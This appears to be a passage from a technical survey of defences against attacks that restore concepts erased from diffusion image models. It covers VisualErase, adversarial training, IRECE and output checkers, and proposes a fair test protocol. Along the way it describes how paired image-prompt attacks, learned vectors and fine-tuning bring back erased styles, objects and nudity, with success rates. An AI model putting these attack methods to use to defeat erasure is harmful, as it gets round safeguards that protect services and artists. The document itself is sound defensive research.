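Publishers of open weights have to worry about further training as well as paired inputs, because people with the weights can use it to undo the erasure. The researchers fine-tuned several Van Gogh-erased models for 100 steps on pictures in his style. CeFlune's model then produced the style for all prompts, up from 1 per cent, while AdvUnlearn's produced it for only 27.5 per cent.

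### VisualErase

VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues released in October 2026, trains the denoiser on pictures that show the concept, each of which has a counterpart with the same layout but without the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the researchers used an image editor, guided by outlines and depth, to make ten realistic versions of each of 100 source pictures.

Let z_src be the latent of the source picture and z_new the latent of its counterpart. Training adds noise ε to the source to get z_t, then asks what noise prediction would make the model recover the counterpart instead. The answer is

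ε\* = (z_t − √ᾱ_t · z_new) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

Substituting the formula for z_t gives

ε\* = ε + √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · (z_src − z_new)

The target is therefore the added noise, ε, plus a multiple of the difference between the source and counterpart latents. In effect, the denoiser learns to remove Van Gogh's brushwork as if it were noise. Suppose one latent value is 3 in the source and 1 in the counterpart, and ᾱ_t is 0.2. The multiple is √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5, so the target is ε + 1. A model that predicts ε + 1 instead of ε recovers the counterpart's value of 1 instead of the source's 3.

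The training loss applies this target twice, with the source picture's caption c and with the empty prompt ∅:

L = ½ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε\*‖² + ½ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) − ε\*‖² + ‖ε_θ(z′_t, t, c_r) − ε_old(z′_t, t, c_r)‖²

The last term protects ordinary abilities by keeping the new model's prediction for the noised counterpart z′_t close to the frozen original's, with either the caption or the empty prompt as c_r.

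This should help against paired inputs. VisualErase trains directly on latents that clearly contain the concept, which ESD's training rarely reaches. The multiple in the target also grows as the noise gets lighter, from 0.5 at ᾱ_t = 0.2 to about 10 at ᾱ_t = 0.99, so the loss puts most weight on lightly noised latents, where an input image has most influence. And if the model learns to make the same prediction with and without the caption, classifier-free guidance has no difference to amplify.

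However, the loss covers only two prompts for each picture, the caption and the empty prompt. An attacker can pair a picture with any other prompt, including a harmless one, and the model has to generalize to those pairs.

All seven attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried on Van Gogh's style failed in every case, including TINA+, the only one that doesn't use text. The attacks succeeded 40 to 96 per cent of the time against the original model, and TINA+ succeeded 46 per cent of the time against STEREO. The next table shows what each part of the loss contributes. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better.

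| Model | TINA+ success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| Caption term only | 66% | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| Empty-prompt term only | 2% | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Both terms | 0% | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Both terms and protection | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |

Nearly all the resistance to TINA+ comes from training with the empty prompt, which TINA+ also uses. The protection term then repairs most of the damage to ordinary pictures. In another test, the researchers trained only the matrices W_K and W_V, and TINA+ succeeded 46 per cent of the time. Training all the attention layers reduced this to zero, which supports the view that editing only the part of the model where text enters leaves it open to attack through the image input.

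The measured success rate for nudity depends on the detector. Xiang and colleagues counted a success only if explicit anatomy was recognizable, and found none for TINA+ or UnlearnDiffAtk. With NudeNet, the detector used in the RECALL and REFORGE experiments, the rates were 19.5 and 30.5 per cent. The NudeNet detections they show include armour, puppets and clothed people, so many of its detections were wrong. But their rule missed 4 of the 19 explicit pictures in the set used to choose its thresholds, so the true rate may be slightly above zero.

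Nobody has tested VisualErase against RECALL, REFORGE or any other attack that pairs an input image with a prompt. The only object it was tested on was tench, and no success rates were reported because the classifier kept mistaking other fish and fishing scenes for tench. It was not tested on parachutes, the concept for which adding an image helped attackers most. Training took 14 minutes on one H100 GPU, not counting the time to make the training pairs.

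### Adversarial training over both inputs

VisualErase trains on ordinary pictures of the concept and doesn't search for the worst ones. The natural extension of AdvUnlearn's text-only search would cover both the picture and the prompt:

min over θ: E[ max over δ and p of R(θ, x + δ, p) ] + λ · E[ D(θ, x_h, p_h) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and p ∈ P

As before, R measures how strongly the output shows the erased concept, and ε and P limit the changes to the picture and the prompt. The second term covers harmless edits, each with a picture x_h and a prompt p_h. D measures how much the new model's output differs from the original model's, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

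The inner search takes the most time, because the defender has to repeat it as the weights change. At the 65 seconds per attack that Liu and colleagues report, running RECALL before each of 1,000 training updates would take 18 hours on their hardware. Adding a 140-second prompt search each time would raise that to 57 hours, and a real joint search would alternate between the two several times. AdvUnlearn took 53 hours to erase parachutes in the November 2026 comparison, on older processors, while CeFlune took 36 minutes.

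Defenders can save time by using only a few search steps, but a weak search finds a value of R below the true maximum. The model may then learn to resist that search but remain vulnerable to a longer one. RECALL's loss would be a poor inner objective, because a search that minimized it perfectly could return the same photograph of a parachute every time.

Defences can also damage harmless editing. The easiest way to make a model resist every adversarial image is to make it rely less on input images in general, but it would then edit them badly. If ε is large, the allowed changes include turning a photograph of a church into one of a parachute, so the defender has to decide whether the model should keep a parachute that was in the user's original photograph. If a skydiver uploaded a holiday photograph and asked for a warmer sky, a model trained to remove every parachute would ruin the picture.

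Some evidence of this trade-off already exists for text-only defences. Li and colleagues say that existing methods lose image fidelity when they erase concepts more strongly. SAeUron, which suppresses selected features inside the model, is an extreme case in the CeFlune comparison. It removed Van Gogh's style from every test picture, but it also removed all five unrelated objects it was supposed to keep.

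### IRECE

The December 2025 paper that introduced *M-ErasureBench* also proposed IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure), a defence added to an already erased model. IRECE intervenes during generation and needs no training.

The procedure pauses denoising about a fifth of the way through. It gives the original model the half-finished latent z_t and the name of the erased concept, and reads the cross-attention maps, which indicate where that concept appears. It enlarges the maps to a common size and adds them up to get a combined map A. Every location where A reaches a threshold τ gets a 1 in the mask M, and the rest get a 0. IRECE then replaces the marked part of the latent with fresh random noise ξ:

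z_t ← (1 − M) ⊙ z_t + M ⊙ ξ

IRECE edits the latent, and the erased model continues generating from the edited version. If the latent contains a parachute over a church, IRECE should remove the parachute and leave the church, and the model fills the gap with something else. Because IRECE works on the latent itself, it doesn't matter whether the parachute came from the prompt or the input image.

The timing is a compromise, because intervening too early disrupts the whole layout, when the picture has too little structure to locate anything, and intervening too late leaves too few steps to blend the patch in. Pure noise also fits better early on, when the surrounding latent is still mostly noise. The threshold is a similar compromise, since a low value removes neighbouring objects and a high value leaves traces of the concept.

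*M-ErasureBench* tests erased models in five ways. One uses text prompts, and the others use learned text vectors and recovered latents, each made either with or without access to the erased model. Vectors learned on the erased model brought the erased object back in 91.1 per cent of pictures for ESD, 90.4 for UCE and 56.0 for Receler. Vectors learned on the original model brought it back in 41.2, 35.7 and 12.4 per cent, respectively.

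The published IRECE results cover only recovered latents. These are the percentages of outputs that contained the erased object when the prompt was empty.

| Erasure method | Latent from erased model | Same, with IRECE | Latent from original model | Same, with IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 | 35.1 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| UCE | 94.9 | 54.5 | 95.2 | 54.7 |
| Receler | 94.4 | 42.2 | 79.0 | 37.9 |

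IRECE cut the rates by 28 to 58 percentage points, but they all remained above the rates for ordinary prompts. UCE did worst, probably because its model can put the same object back into the gap that IRECE makes, much as the original model would. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between objects. With latents from the UCE model, IRECE reduced the rate for trucks from 95 to 27 per cent, but the rate for cars only from 98 to 82.

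IRECE helped less on ESD when the prompt named the object, which is closer to how RECALL works. With latents from the original model, the rate fell from 39.5 to 32.1 per cent. No experiment tested IRECE on an optimized paired input or on ordinary image-to-image generation. An attacker who knew about IRECE could look for pictures in which the attention maps fail to locate the concept.

The paper supports its claim about image quality with example pictures rather than FID or CLIP scores, and all the examples contain the erased object. For an editing service, a test on pictures without that object would be more important. If the program rescales each attention map so that its highest value is 1, some part of every picture will pass a threshold below 1, and IRECE will damage harmless edits too.

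IRECE suits a hosted service better than a public release. It needs the original model to read the attention maps, so a developer who released IRECE publicly would also have to release the unerased generator. In the tests with full access, the paper's algorithm avoids this problem by using the erased model's own maps, but a user could still delete the IRECE step.

### Checking the finished picture

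An output checker examines only the result, so it can be used against joint optimization as well as simpler attacks, and it can run after any of the other defences. *Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found that output checkers can also make mistakes.

Suppose an attack gets past the erased model 45 per cent of the time and a checker misses one in ten of the resulting pictures. If the failures are independent, 4.5 per cent of attempts succeed. An attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once, so a service would also need to limit repeated attempts after a block.

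False alarms are the main drawback for users. In the VisualErase experiments, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 pictures in which the stricter rule detected nothing explicit. Those pictures came from an attack, so the rate for ordinary requests should be lower, but a service that used the same threshold would have blocked all 36.

### What a fair test would include

Defences and attacks both look stronger in tests where the other side doesn't adapt. A fair test would finalize the defence first, then let the attacker optimize against the whole system. For IRECE, that means running the attack with the noise replacement switched on and averaging over its random patches. For a hosted service, the test should also include an attacker who knows which defence is in use but has no access to the weights.

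The test also needs controls that separate the effects of the picture, the prompt and the optimization:

| Input image | Prompt | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Names the concept | Whether ordinary erasure works |
| Unaltered, shows the concept | Names the concept | What any relevant picture adds |
| Unaltered, shows the concept | Harmless | How much the picture conveys by itself |
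| Optimized | Fixed | The strength of an image attack |
| Unaltered | Optimized | The strength of a text attack with a picture present |
| Optimized | Optimized with the image | The strength of a joint attack |
| Harmless | Harmless | How much usefulness the defence costs |

Every attack condition, including the unoptimized ones, should get the same number of generated pictures and detector checks, with fresh noise for each try. Existing budgets vary: Zou and colleagues allowed ten generations, RECALL used 50 steps, and the IVO attack in the CeFlune paper chose from 30 candidates for each prompt. Computing time needs a limit too, since one attack may take an hour to prepare a single picture.

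A defence's final score should reflect the most successful attack, since an attacker can choose which one to use. The CeFlune paper defines resistance as the worst result over all attacks, but its main comparison ranks methods by the average over five. Attacks succeed against CeFlune 23.7 per cent of the time on average, but RECALL alone succeeds 45 per cent of the time. An even better score would count a prompt as broken if any of the attacks works on it, within a total budget shared across the attacks.

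If the defence includes an output checker, a different detector or a person has to judge the results. Otherwise the checker blocks every picture that the test would count as a success, so the measured attack success rate is always zero. The test also needs enough attempts. Zero successes in 50 independent attempts, as in VisualErase's Van Gogh tests, is still consistent with a true success rate of almost 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a success.

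Tests of usefulness should also include uploaded pictures. Xiang and colleagues measured usefulness on 30,000 everyday captions, and the CeFlune paper on 200, but neither set includes uploaded pictures. A model could do well on both and still ruin photographs that users ask it to edit. The harmless edits should include pictures unrelated to the concept, such as a church when the erased concept is a parachute, and lookalikes such as umbrellas and hot-air balloons. Comparing each result with the original model's edit of the same picture, using the same prompt and noise, would show how much the defence changed the output. Photographs that already contain a parachute should be tested separately, with a rule set in advance for whether the model should keep it.
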